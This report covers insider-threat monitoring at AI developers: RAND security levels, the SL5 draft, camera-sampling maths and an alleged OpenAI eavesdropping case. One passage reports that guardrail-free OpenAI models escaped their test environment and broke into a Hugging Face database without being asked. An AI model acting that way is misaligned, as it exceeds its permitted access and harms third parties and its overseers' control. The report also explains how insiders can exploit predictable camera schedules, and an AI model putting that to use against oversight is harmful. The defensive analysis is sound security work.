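# Monitoring and audit logging at AI development facilities to detect insider and unauthorised misuse

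## What AI developers need to watch, and why

Companies that build advanced AI systems keep their most valuable property in computer files that many of their staff need to work with every day. They use monitoring and audit logging to find out what people do with that access. An audit log is a collection of audit records, each showing who did what, to which object, when, from where and with what result. Monitoring means examining those records, or live signals such as camera feeds and network traffic, to detect misuse.

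AI developers need to watch insiders, meaning employees, contractors or data-centre workers who could misuse their authorised access, and outsiders who have an insider's password or badge. Unauthorised misuse means using, copying or altering models, data or systems beyond what the company permitted. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person, also count as users, and the company has to trace their actions to somebody. Nuclear plants, classified facilities, high-containment laboratories and casinos have watched trusted staff for decades, and AI developers can learn a lot from them.

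### The parts of a facility

An AI development facility usually has more than one building. In the offices, researchers discuss unreleased work, draw it on whiteboards and open it on their screens. Repositories store the shared source code and the history of every change to it. How much of that code an employee can see depends on the company. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that anybody with access to its code could see the technical details of many company projects. According to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, most of that code was in one large repository. OpenAI responded that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the large one holds no model weights.

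Developers train AI models on clusters, which are thousands of AI chips wired together to work as one machine. A cluster holds the training data, the training program and the model during training. Clusters sit in data centres, which some developers own and others rent from a cloud company. When a developer rents, the cloud company's technicians can reach the hardware, and the cloud company rather than the developer holds the door and machine records.

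Developers also run internal services that let staff use models not yet available to the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally from late February 2026, about six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch.

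*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US policy research institute RAND (2024), lists five activities: training, research, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. A developer has to examine all five because, as RAND points out, an attacker can steal a less secure copy of a model however good the security is everywhere else.

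### Weights, checkpoints and helpful-only models

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. During training, engineers periodically save copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure or compare stages. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model, so a company that monitors only the final file misses much of what a thief would want.

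The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND expects that size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The size helps only if the developer knows where the copies are. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into the data centres.

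A helpful-only model is an internal version without the refusals and filters of the public one. Researchers need such versions to find out what a model can do without these restrictions. Anthropic, for example, gave one to participants in a trial of whether Mythos Preview helps people write virology protocols. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes a cyber test in which guardrail-free versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped their test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. No employee asked for that attack, but an employee with the same access could have asked for one, so the list of people who can use a helpful-only model deserves as much attention as the list of people who can copy weights.

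A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights as it can a stolen password, because the copy runs on machines that the developer can neither see nor switch off. Copying also leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. According to RAND, the thief would then need only computing power and the model's architecture, which determines how a computer combines the weights and which the thief might infer from them. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. By 2024, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked. RAND cites press reports of leaks at Meta and at the French developer Mistral.

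Monitoring is most valuable before egress, the moment when data leave the protected network or building. With an alert an hour later, the company can identify what it has lost but cannot get the model back.

### Theft, sabotage and direct misuse

Delaney and colleagues sort the harm a rogue insider could do into stealing model weights, sabotaging the company's research, and directly misusing its models. Insiders can also steal research secrets. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design.

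An insider can sabotage a model without anything leaving the company, so a system that watches outgoing traffic won't detect it. For example, an insider could poison the data used to train the next model or corrupt the AI-based graders that score it during training. Delaney and colleagues give both as hypothetical cases and warn that such damage could compound over time and be hard to detect. Thiergart adds that covert sabotage might at first show only as a model that performs somewhat worse than it should. To detect and trace sabotage, the company needs a record of every change to training data, training code and tests, including who made it.

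In direct misuse, an insider uses the model for a forbidden purpose without stealing it. Delaney and colleagues worry most about weapons development and large cyberattacks. In a far smaller alleged case, an OpenAI engineer used an AI tool meant for staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing described by NDTV. The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates the kind of evidence needed to detect such misuse. Because the engineer was entitled to use the tool, a login record would have looked ordinary, and only his questions could have revealed his purpose.

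### Who might do it

Careless staff probably cause the most leaks, for example by saying too much at a conference or putting a file where it should not be. A malicious employee acts deliberately, out of grievance, out of ideology or for money, and knows which systems matter.

A state's intelligence service may bribe or blackmail a loyal employee, or instruct someone to apply for a job at the developer. Such an insider has professional help and may not fear dismissal. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic conceded in its February 2026 risk report that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had achieved.

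Contractors can have the same access as employees but work for another firm, often on that firm's equipment, so their employer may hold some of the evidence about them. An outsider using stolen credentials looks like the legitimate employee in the records. RAND observes that measures against insiders therefore also reduce the risk from intruders who masquerade as them. Investigators still need attribution, which means tying an action to a particular person. An audit record names an account, and investigators must determine whether the employee, a thief with the password, or an AI agent running under the employee's name was using it.

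RAND consulted about thirty security and AI experts, who agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large reduction unnecessary, infeasible or not worthwhile. Each person with access adds to the ordinary activity that a monitoring system must distinguish from theft.

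### RAND's five security levels

Security in this field is usually measured on RAND's scale of five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker a system at that level can likely stop. For SL1 that is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and for SL2 a capable individual with several weeks and up to $10,000. SL3 covers criminal groups of about ten professionals with months and up to $1 million, and is the first level to include protection against insiders. RAND left insiders out of SL2, though it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL4 should withstand the standard operations of leading intelligence services, with roughly 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. SL5 should plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable,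 and a cross-industry task force, which Thiergart co-leads, has since been working to make it possible. Her informal guess in May 2025 was that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The top of the scale is the least settled, since some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

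### Logging, monitoring and auditing

Logging, monitoring and auditing are different activities, though the terms are often used interchangeably. Logging is recording events. Monitoring is reviewing them, manually or with software, soon enough to act. Auditing is a later, more systematic check of the records against the rules, preferably by someone who neither did the work nor runs the system.

RAND calls for logging at lower security levels than continuing monitoring. At SL1, a company keeps an access log or audit trail. At SL2, it logs all sensitive interactions with the weights and tracks copies on its network. RAND calls for continuing manual monitoring of those interactions and automated detection of anomalies only at SL3. SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs. A company could therefore fully meet SL2's logging requirement while nobody reads most of the logs. For the same reason,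 Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report separately whether they log all use of internal models and whether they analyse the logs for unusual patterns.

Records deter misuse, help detect it, and let investigators reconstruct what happened. Deterrence depends on what staff believe, so RAND's SL3 includes making employees aware that the company monitors their interactions with the weights. Detection depends on speed and on keeping alerts few enough that someone can look into each one. Reconstruction requires complete records with accurate times, kept for a long time, because investigators do not know in advance which routine entry from months earlier they will need.

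A design that is good for one of these jobs can be bad at another. A conspicuous camera that takes one picture every ten seconds may deter a casual thief but miss the few seconds in which somebody plugs in a storage device. A system that raises excellent alerts but discards everything that didn't trigger one might stop a theft and leave no record of the weeks the thief spent preparing it. An archive that keeps everything but that nobody reads will support a prosecution without preventing the theft of the weights. RAND also recommends honeypots at SL3, which are decoys that no one has a legitimate reason to touch. They can detect a snooping insider, but only while the insider doesn't know which files they are.

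The right balance between fast detection and complete records depends on the harm. For theft of weights, detection matters most before the weights leave the company's systems, because stolen weights can't be recalled. After sabotage, a complete history matters more than a fast alarm, because the company must work out which datasets, code changes and later models the saboteur touched. Monitoring probably deters careless and opportunistic staff most, and someone whom a foreign intelligence service will protect least.

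### Why algorithmic secrets are harder to watch

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, are less clearly defined than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

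Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A network monitor can detect terabytes moving towards the edge of the network, but not a spoken sentence. A developer can remove a whole class of risks to weights by requiring that they stay on servers and never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think such complete isolation may be infeasible for insights, which exist at once in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Their list of 44 ways to steal insights includes several that have little to do with computers, among them reading over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and surveillance inside the office. The last has now been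 alleged. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against the engineer in the staff-tool allegation. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights or source code.

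To detect leaks of this kind, a company has to monitor people more than files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels. From the third upwards, they list software that looks for unusual behaviour by employees, controls on copying and screen capture, and monitoring of what passes between research groups. The fourth adds soundproofed rooms and screening at the exit. Several of the experts they consulted with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that the physical measures were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states.

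Both camps agreed on compartmentalisation, which means splitting research into closed groups so that each secret reaches only the people who need it. It reduces the number of people and devices to watch, but slows collaboration. It also helps investigators. Conversations usually leave no audit record, so after a leak by word of mouth, a company's best evidence may be an accurate, dated list of who knew the secret.

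## Cameras, doors and room searches

A company has to monitor its rooms and doors as well as its networks to detect eavesdropping or a drive being carried out in someone's pocket. Classified offices, nuclear sites and disease laboratories work under detailed rules for this. A criminal case at OpenAI in October 2026 has made some of the practical problems public.

### From the asset to the guard

Security designers start by listing what needs protecting and where it is. Besides the racks that hold the weights, an AI developer's list should include backup drives, failed disks waiting for destruction, the hardware that holds encryption keys, workstations that can reach the cluster, and the rooms where executives and researchers talk.

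The designers then trace every path to each asset. An intruder might use a window or a loading bay, while staff, cleaners and repair technicians come through the door with a badge. The designers also trace paths out, because someone could carry a disk out in a bag or overhear a conversation through a thin wall. They draw the paths on a floor plan, look for points that all of them pass through, and put sensors there. If there is no such point, sealing a door or moving all the drives into one room may help more than buying sensors.

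Someone must be able to assess an alarm and respond in time. Suppose a guard needs one minute to decide that an alarm is real and the response team needs four minutes to reach the room. The barriers still ahead when the alarm sounds must then delay the intruder for more than five minutes. Barriers the intruder has already passed don't count, because the response hadn't started. A sensor on an outer door with strong barriers behind it is therefore more useful than the same sensor on the rack.

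An alarm helps little if guards can't tell whether it is real, and this step is easy to neglect. In an invented example, a sensor detects 95 per cent of intrusions, guards who can't see the room recognise only 60 per cent of those alarms as real, and responders arrive in time in 90 per cent of the cases they are sent to. If the three chances are independent, the system stops 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 of intrusions, or about 51 per cent. A better sensor that detects 99 per cent raises the result only to 53 per cent. Keeping the original sensor but adding a camera that lets guards judge 95 per cent of alarms correctly raises it to 81 per cent. Guards also tire of alarms they can't assess, and one who has walked to the same door twenty times and found nothing may simply reset the alarm the next time.

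US regulations require some high-risk sites to be able to assess intrusion alarms. Under 10 CFR 73.55, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires power reactors to show alarms and the matching video together in at least two continuously staffed on-site alarm stations. 42 CFR Part 73 covers laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat. In laboratories with the most dangerous of these agents, the people who monitor intrusion alarms must be able to evaluate and interpret them. Those laboratories also need three barriers, and either responders who can arrive within 15 minutes or barriers that will hold until they do.

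This timing assumes that barriers slow the intruder down, but an insider's badge opens the doors at once and sets off no alarm. In its guidance on insider threats at nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists the insider's advantages as access, authority and knowledge of the site, and warns that an insider can spread a theft over a long period. To guard against insiders, a company therefore has to rely more on a second person in the room, searches on the way out, and records that investigators can compare later. NRC rules require each reactor operator to run an insider mitigation programme that combines physical protection with cyber security, trustworthiness checks, and drug and alcohol testing.

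### ICD 705 and the SL5 draft

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) when building rooms for their most sensitive information. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts parts of the directive for AI developers. The paper is a preliminary draft from the task force working towards SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, and it is a proposal rather than a description of what any developer has built.

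The draft divides buildings into Red Zones, where people and systems can reach protected models and secrets, and Black Zones, which have no network path to them. An office in San Francisco connected to the protected network must therefore meet the same rules as a distant data centre. A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. The walls block sound and radio signals, and staff may not use wireless devices inside. Fences and controlled areas further out give guards a chance to detect intruders before they reach the Red Zone.

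Sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Thiergart and colleagues take their alarm response times from ICD 705. Responders have five minutes for open storage, where secret material is accessible outside a safe, and 15 minutes for closed storage, where the material is in an approved container whenever the room is empty. A working cluster can't be locked in a safe overnight, so five minutes seems the more natural figure for a server room.

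It is still unsettled how much of ICD 705 a developer needs. Thiergart and colleagues say it depends on whether the developer mainly fears theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, AI systems acting on their own, and theft of algorithmic secrets. Soundproofing, for example, does a great deal to protect research meetings but almost nothing to protect weights. A developer can't put off the decision for long, because it can't add thick walls and shielding to a finished building at short notice. The first draft focuses on work that needs this kind of lead time, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

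In another part of the draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the areas that hold the weights, with any larger transfer sent on encrypted drives. This would make theft over the network much harder, but staff would sometimes have a legitimate reason to carry weights out of the building, which makes the doors more important. The company would then need to record each drive's serial number, who took it, and when it arrived.

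### What each control can prove

A badge record shows which badge opened which door and when, but not who was carrying the badge or how many people walked through. The select-agent rules require laboratories to record the names of each person who enters and any escort, along with the date and time of entry. Investigators can use such a record to place somebody in the room, but they also need an exit time to know how long the person stayed. With readers on both sides of the door, a company can work out who is inside at any moment, and its system can refuse a badge that appears to be inside already.

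The same rules require laboratories to record who takes an agent out of long-term storage and who returns it. Even a perfect inventory can miss a theft, because a scientist could take a tiny sample and grow more of it, much as an engineer could copy a file. This weakness complicated the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters.

Interlocking doors are meant to stop people from following a colleague in. Each person steps into a small vestibule, where the inner door can open only after the outer door has closed. Thiergart and colleagues want such a vestibule at every entrance to a Red Zone, with sensors to detect a second person and an identity check in addition to the badge. Together these measures show fairly well that one identified person went in, but not what that person was carrying.

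Cameras can fill part of that gap if each has a clear purpose. A camera at the door should capture faces, so that investigators can check who was using a badge. A camera on a rack should capture hands and record often enough to catch a brief act. The two sets of records also need matching clocks, or an innocent employee who entered two minutes later may look like the culprit. A rack camera can show somebody plugging in a device, but investigators usually need the server's records to see what data moved.

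In the SL5 draft, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level below, must stay with someone who holds that clearance, and the company logs everything the escorted person does. The log shows that an escort was assigned and what the visitor was supposed to do. It is weaker evidence of what the visitor did, because an escort who doesn't understand the equipment may write "replaced faulty part" in good faith when the technician did something else. A work order, a record from the rack's lock and a photograph of the finished job would each help check the escort's account.

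Two-person integrity, the rule that nobody may be alone with a protected asset, applies to even the most trusted staff. The IAEA's definition requires both people to be authorised and knowledgeable. Knowledge matters because someone who can't tell a routine repair from an improper one is unlikely to notice misuse. The rule also fails if the two collude or if one of them stops paying attention. A company can at least enforce the headcount automatically, by using the entry and exit readers to raise an alarm whenever only one person remains inside.

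Two people in a room still can't prevent a third from copying weights remotely. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add dual authorisation, in which the system refuses a sensitive operation until two people approve it. They build on guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

Searching people as they leave is the most direct measure against carrying stolen items out. At facilities with weapons-usable nuclear material, NRC rules generally require two separate searches of each person leaving the area where the material is accessible. Guards there can use radiation detectors, but AI developers have no detector that can tell a disk full of weights from an ordinary phone. Their searches therefore work best where staff leave all personal electronics in lockers outside, so that any device guards find at the exit needs an explanation.

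A search that finds no hidden microphones does not rule out one that was missed or is planted later. If staff search a room every seven days, a device planted at a random time would be there for three and a half days on average before the next search. Photographs and serial numbers of the equipment that belongs in each room make searches quicker and better, because staff can see at once what is new. Radio scanning also helps, but only alongside a physical inspection, because some recorders store sound without transmitting it.

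### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recording device plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was inside a wad of toilet paper. According to the US Department of Justice, the company concluded that somebody had installed it around 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that staff found it during a routine check.

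The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not gone to trial.

The device that OpenAI called sophisticated was hobbyist hardware. Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that prosecutors described a microcontroller with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor, on sale for $24. OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from its memory card, so they could not determine from the device alone what it had recorded.

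The room had no camera when the listening device was placed there. On several dates, cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room, which prosecutors say he had no authority to enter. News accounts of the complaint differ on the number of occasions. KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) gives half a dozen in September, and The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) gives nearly a dozen. Either number is weak evidence by itself, because people walk past meeting rooms all day. An access reader on the door and a camera facing it would have narrowed the search to the people who went in.

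After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* describes an image in the complaint that, according to prosecutors, shows Alfozan entering on 5 October and looking behind the television. This is much stronger evidence than the corridor footage if few people knew about the device by then, but it doesn't show anyone installing it. Prosecutors allege that on the same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

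Investigators also had digital records. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting-room capacities, calendars and the places where executives met outside partners. Antena 3 identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex. Between 24 and 30 September, a chatbot account associated with his wife allegedly received questions about building, hiding and remotely operating an audio recorder. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that investigators said this account shared several identifiers with his own and that some of the questions concerned the specific device in the conference room. Shared identifiers can link two accounts to the same devices or household, but they don't show who typed the questions. The camera image and the bag matter partly because they don't depend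 on that link.

OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee. It did not answer the Los Angeles Times' request for more information, so outsiders can't judge how much the models contributed beyond what a search of the footage and query records would have found.

Later filings suggest the first discovery may have revealed only part of what happened. Prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) quotes that filing, under a headline that treats the allegations as fact. Antena 3 puts the total at more than 160 hours and attributes the recordings to the device behind the television. The dates conflict with that account, because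 a device installed on 28 September and found on 30 September could have recorded at most about three days of sound. If prosecutors are right about the files, either OpenAI's installation date is only for the last of several placements or there was another recorder.

UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune, adds that his phone allegedly held photographs of another recording device and of televisions in other OpenAI rooms. Prosecutors think he may have been preparing to place more devices. A company that finds one recorder should therefore search every similar room at once and preserve several weeks of older footage before the system overwrites it.

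The defence disputes the meaning of much of this evidence. Alfozan's lawyers have described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. They said the electronic devices that prosecutors pointed to in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. His family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The government presented these as a sign of flight, and his lawyer said the trip had been booked in advance.

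A judge refused bail on 19 October but ordered Alfozan's release in November on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports that prosecutors had by then told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They also said his computer held trade-secret material. The charge is still interception of conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and the court has set the trial for 20 January.

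In this case, a camera without a microphone, aimed at the door and the back of the television and switched on only between meetings, would record anyone installing a device but much less of everything else. Putting an ordinary camera in every meeting room would be clumsy, because it would create a new recording of the meetings the company wants to keep secret, and privacy law may restrict it.

### A floor plan with a weight-storage room

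This example uses an invented floor in a developer's building. A corridor leads from the lifts to a vestibule, which opens into a room with twelve racks, a cabinet of encrypted drives and a maintenance workstation. The room also has an emergency exit to a stairwell. A meeting room is across the corridor. The table lists the sensors in each place and the main coverage gap, meaning a relevant action that would leave no usable record.

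| Place | Sensors and records | Remaining coverage gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vestibule | Readers in both directions, one-person sensor, face camera | What people carry | Lockers for electronics outside; search at exit |
| Racks | Electronic locks, door switches, cameras along the front | Work on cables at the back | Rear cameras; photographs after each repair |
| Drive cabinet | Lock that needs two badges; list of serial numbers | Copying of a drive while it is away | Keys held by different staff; signed record at each handover |
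| Workstation | Camera on the seat; login record | Which of two people in the room typed a command | Separate logins and a fresh identity check for sensitive commands |
| Emergency exit | Door alarm; cameras on both sides | What people carry out during an evacuation | Guard at the assembly point; count of drives afterwards |
| Meeting room | Door reader; camera on door and television between meetings | A recorder brought in by a participant | Electronics left outside; dated attendance list |

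Suppose someone forces the emergency exit from the stairwell at night, and the alarm sounds as the door gives way. A guard confirms the intrusion on camera in 45 seconds, and the response team takes another three and a half minutes to arrive. The total of four minutes and 15 seconds is within the five minutes in the SL5 draft, but the drive cabinet holds for only three minutes, so the intruder has access to the drives for 75 seconds before the team arrives.

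The company could buy a stronger cabinet or move the detection further out, because a response time is adequate only if the barriers left after detection hold for longer. If the emergency door takes two minutes to force, a sensor in the stairwell would alert the team before the intruder starts on it. The door and the cabinet would then hold for five minutes in total, and the team would arrive with 45 seconds to spare.

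None of that helps when two authorised technicians come in by day to replace a failed disk. The readers log both, the rack's lock opens for their work order, and a camera records them at rack seven for six minutes. When one steps out to take a call, the system counts one person inside and raises an alarm. The guard tells the remaining technician to stop work and leave the room until the colleague returns.

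The records now show who was there and which rack they opened. Two disks of the same model look identical on camera, so the records don't yet show that the disk in the destruction bin came out of that rack. The technicians can confirm this by scanning the serial number at the rack and again at the bin, with both of them present.

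## Continuous and sampled recording

With continuous capture, the company records everything within reach of a camera or logging system. With sampled capture, it records only some moments or events, for example by photographing a rack every few minutes. With sampled review, it captures everything but has staff examine only a selection.

People often use "sampling" for both sampled capture, which records only some events, and sampled review, which checks only some of the records. The difference matters if a company learns in June that somebody copied a checkpoint in March. If the company recorded every session but staff reviewed only 5 per cent, they probably missed the theft at the time but can still find it in the logs. If the company recorded only 5 per cent of events, it probably has no record of the theft.

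### The chance of recording a brief act

Suppose a camera takes a picture every T seconds and an act in front of it lasts d seconds. If the person doesn't know when the pictures are due, the wait from the start of the act to the next picture is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The camera records the act if that wait is no longer than d, so the chance is

P = min(1, d/T)

The "min" caps the result at 1, because an act longer than the interval will always appear in at least one picture. If a camera photographs a rack every five minutes, someone who spends 90 seconds there has a 90/300, or 30 per cent, chance of being photographed.

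The camera could instead take pictures at random moments, at an average rate of r per second. To find the chance in this case, divide the act into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rd/n of containing a picture, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rd/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rd), and the chance of at least one picture is

P = 1 − exp(−rd)

With the same average of one picture per five minutes, rd is 0.3 and the chance of capturing the act is about 26 per cent. Random timing does slightly worse because some pictures fall close together, and a second picture of the same act adds less than the first.

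Both formulas apply to the act itself, not to any lasting evidence of it. Plugging a recorder into the back of a television might take 20 seconds, and a camera that takes a picture every five minutes has only a 7 per cent chance of showing who did it. If the recorder stays in plain view of the camera for two days, it will appear in more than 500 pictures. Like a weekly room search, sampled capture shows lasting conditions well but often misses brief acts.

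### When somebody knows the schedule

An employee may learn a camera's schedule from a status light, from old footage or from helping to install the system. If the pictures are always taken at five-minute marks, an act shorter than five minutes can fit entirely between two of them, and the 30 per cent chance of recording the act then falls to zero. Keeping the schedule secret is a weak defence against insiders, because some of them run the cameras.

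Random timing works even if everybody knows the method and the average rate, r. *Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998) prefers it for measuring internet traffic, partly because nobody can manipulate the results by anticipating the next measurement. Before each picture, a computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and waits −ln(U)/r seconds. The time since the last picture then cannot be used to predict when the next will come. Someone who starts just after a picture faces the same 26 per cent chance as someone who starts four minutes later.

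If the waits between pictures average five minutes, about one in twenty lasts more than 15 minutes. Paxson warns that setting a maximum wait makes pictures predictable near the limit. For example, if every wait up to ten minutes is equally likely, the average is still five minutes, but after nine minutes without a picture, one must come within the next minute. Just after a picture, the chance of another within 90 seconds is only 15 per cent. Announcing a fixed number of pictures per hour also makes them easier to predict.

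If the company can take pictures often enough, it doesn't need random timing. A picture every 90 seconds is certain to record a 90-second act, even if the person knows the schedule. With random timing, the camera would need to take a picture every 30 seconds on average to have a 95 per cent chance of recording the same act. Random timing makes sense when pictures must be further apart than the act is long, and it works better against repeated misuse than against a single act. If each 90-second visit has a 26 per cent chance of being recorded, the chance of recording at least one of five separate visits is 78 per cent.

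### Recording on a trigger

With event-triggered capture, a sensor or software rule starts the recording. This saves a lot of storage in a room that is empty most of the day, but it can miss acts that don't set off the trigger. For example, a camera that starts when a rack door opens won't record a technician who works on cables outside the rack.

The best triggers for recording respond to something that the recorded act can't avoid producing. At some fuel plants, the IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses neutron detectors to trigger cameras. When a container of plutonium arrives at the measuring station, its radiation starts the camera, which photographs the container's identification. Model weights emit no such signal, so a developer has to rely on indirect signs, such as an opened lock, a newly connected device or a request to read a checkpoint.

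A second trigger helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a motion sensor responds to 90 per cent of acts and a door switch to 95 per cent. If their failures are independent, both miss only 0.5 per cent of acts (0.1 × 0.05). This calculation does not hold if one power cut can disable both. Where nuclear material is hard to reach for checking, the IAEA often monitors a likely removal route with two devices that don't fail for the same reasons, such as a seal and a camera.

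Companies can also take occasional random pictures alongside the triggered ones, to check for visits that the trigger misses and that might otherwise go unnoticed. If 200 random pictures show somebody at a rack and the trigger responded in only 180 of those cases, it is missing about one visit in ten.

Recording that starts at a trigger misses what happened just before it. A camera can avoid this by continuously storing the last few minutes of footage and saving them when an alarm goes off. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) describes a similar system for software, in which each machine briefly holds the records of all requests. After a trigger, a central service collects the relevant records, and the machines discard the rest as they age. This works well for faults that show up quickly, but much less well for theft, which a company may not discover until months later, after the machines have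 discarded the evidence.

### How the IAEA sets its cameras

The IAEA uses cameras to monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits, and says it maintained more than 1,300 of them in 2021. Not all of them need to record continuously, because the agency bases the interval between recordings on the fastest way the material could be removed.

The IAEA's 2011 guide to safeguards equipment says a camera must take at least two images of any item that moves, so that inspectors can see which way it went. If the camera records at a fixed interval, that interval must be significantly shorter than the fastest removal time. A camera may instead record when the scene changes or another sensor triggers it. At a fixed interval, two images are certain only if the interval is at most half the removal time, so a 90-second removal requires a picture every 45 seconds. With a picture every 60 seconds, the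 camera is still certain to capture one image of the removal, but it captures a second only half the time.

Knowing such a schedule gives no one an advantage. The schedule also needs little storage. One of the cameras in the guide could store up to 150,000 images on a two-gigabyte card, enough for 78 days at 45-second intervals. The system then about to replace it could record at most one image per second, which would fill the same card in under two days.

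An AI developer can copy the IAEA's method of setting the interval between pictures, but the interval will often be much shorter. Spent fuel is heavy, dangerously radioactive and slow to move, whereas a technician can pull a disk from a server in perhaps ten seconds. The developer would need a picture at least every five seconds, and might as well record ordinary video. The IAEA also finds cameras most effective in storage areas where few ordinary activities could be mistaken for a removal. Cameras would therefore work better for a cabinet of encrypted drives than for a room where technicians replace parts all day.

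According to the guide, pictures taken on schedule are inconclusive if the area is dark, so the IAEA has developed battery-powered lights as a backup.

### What Nevada requires of casinos

Cheating at cards can take a fraction of a second, so casinos need much faster recording. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Surveillance Standards for Nonrestricted Licensees* (2023) required recorders capable of 30 images per second, and set a minimum of 7.5 for cameras in gaming areas that the standards didn't specifically cover. By the fixed-interval formula, a hand movement lasting a tenth of a second has a 75 per cent chance of appearing at 7.5 images per second, and should appear in three images at 30.

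Those standards defined a dedicated camera as one that continuously records a specific activity, but casinos could use time-lapse recording with advance approval. They could also use motion-activated cameras to monitor some cashier transactions and stored boxes of cash from the tables. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to the Surveillance Standards for Nonrestricted Licensees* (2026) struck out these options. The Board's final rules, *Surveillance Standards for Nonrestricted and Restricted Licensees* (2026), now require dedicated cameras to record continuously.

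One exception remains for keno and bingo, where an automatically activated camera may record the draw. A reliable trigger is probably easy to build in this case because a draw, unlike a theft, has a clearly marked start.

The Board also removed the frame-rate requirements. Casinos now need equipment that can record and play back in real time, with enough clarity to meet the other standards. This allows for better technology, but it is harder to test than a specific frame rate. A developer writing its own camera policy should set a minimum frame rate based on the shortest act it wants to capture.

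How closely a casino must watch an activity depends partly on the money at stake. Most slot machines that can pay out more than $500,000 need dedicated cameras, as do card tables with a progressive jackpot of at least $25,000. For an ordinary table, the casino only has to be able to monitor and record it. An AI developer could similarly vary recording by room, with continuous video where people can access the model weights and less recording elsewhere.

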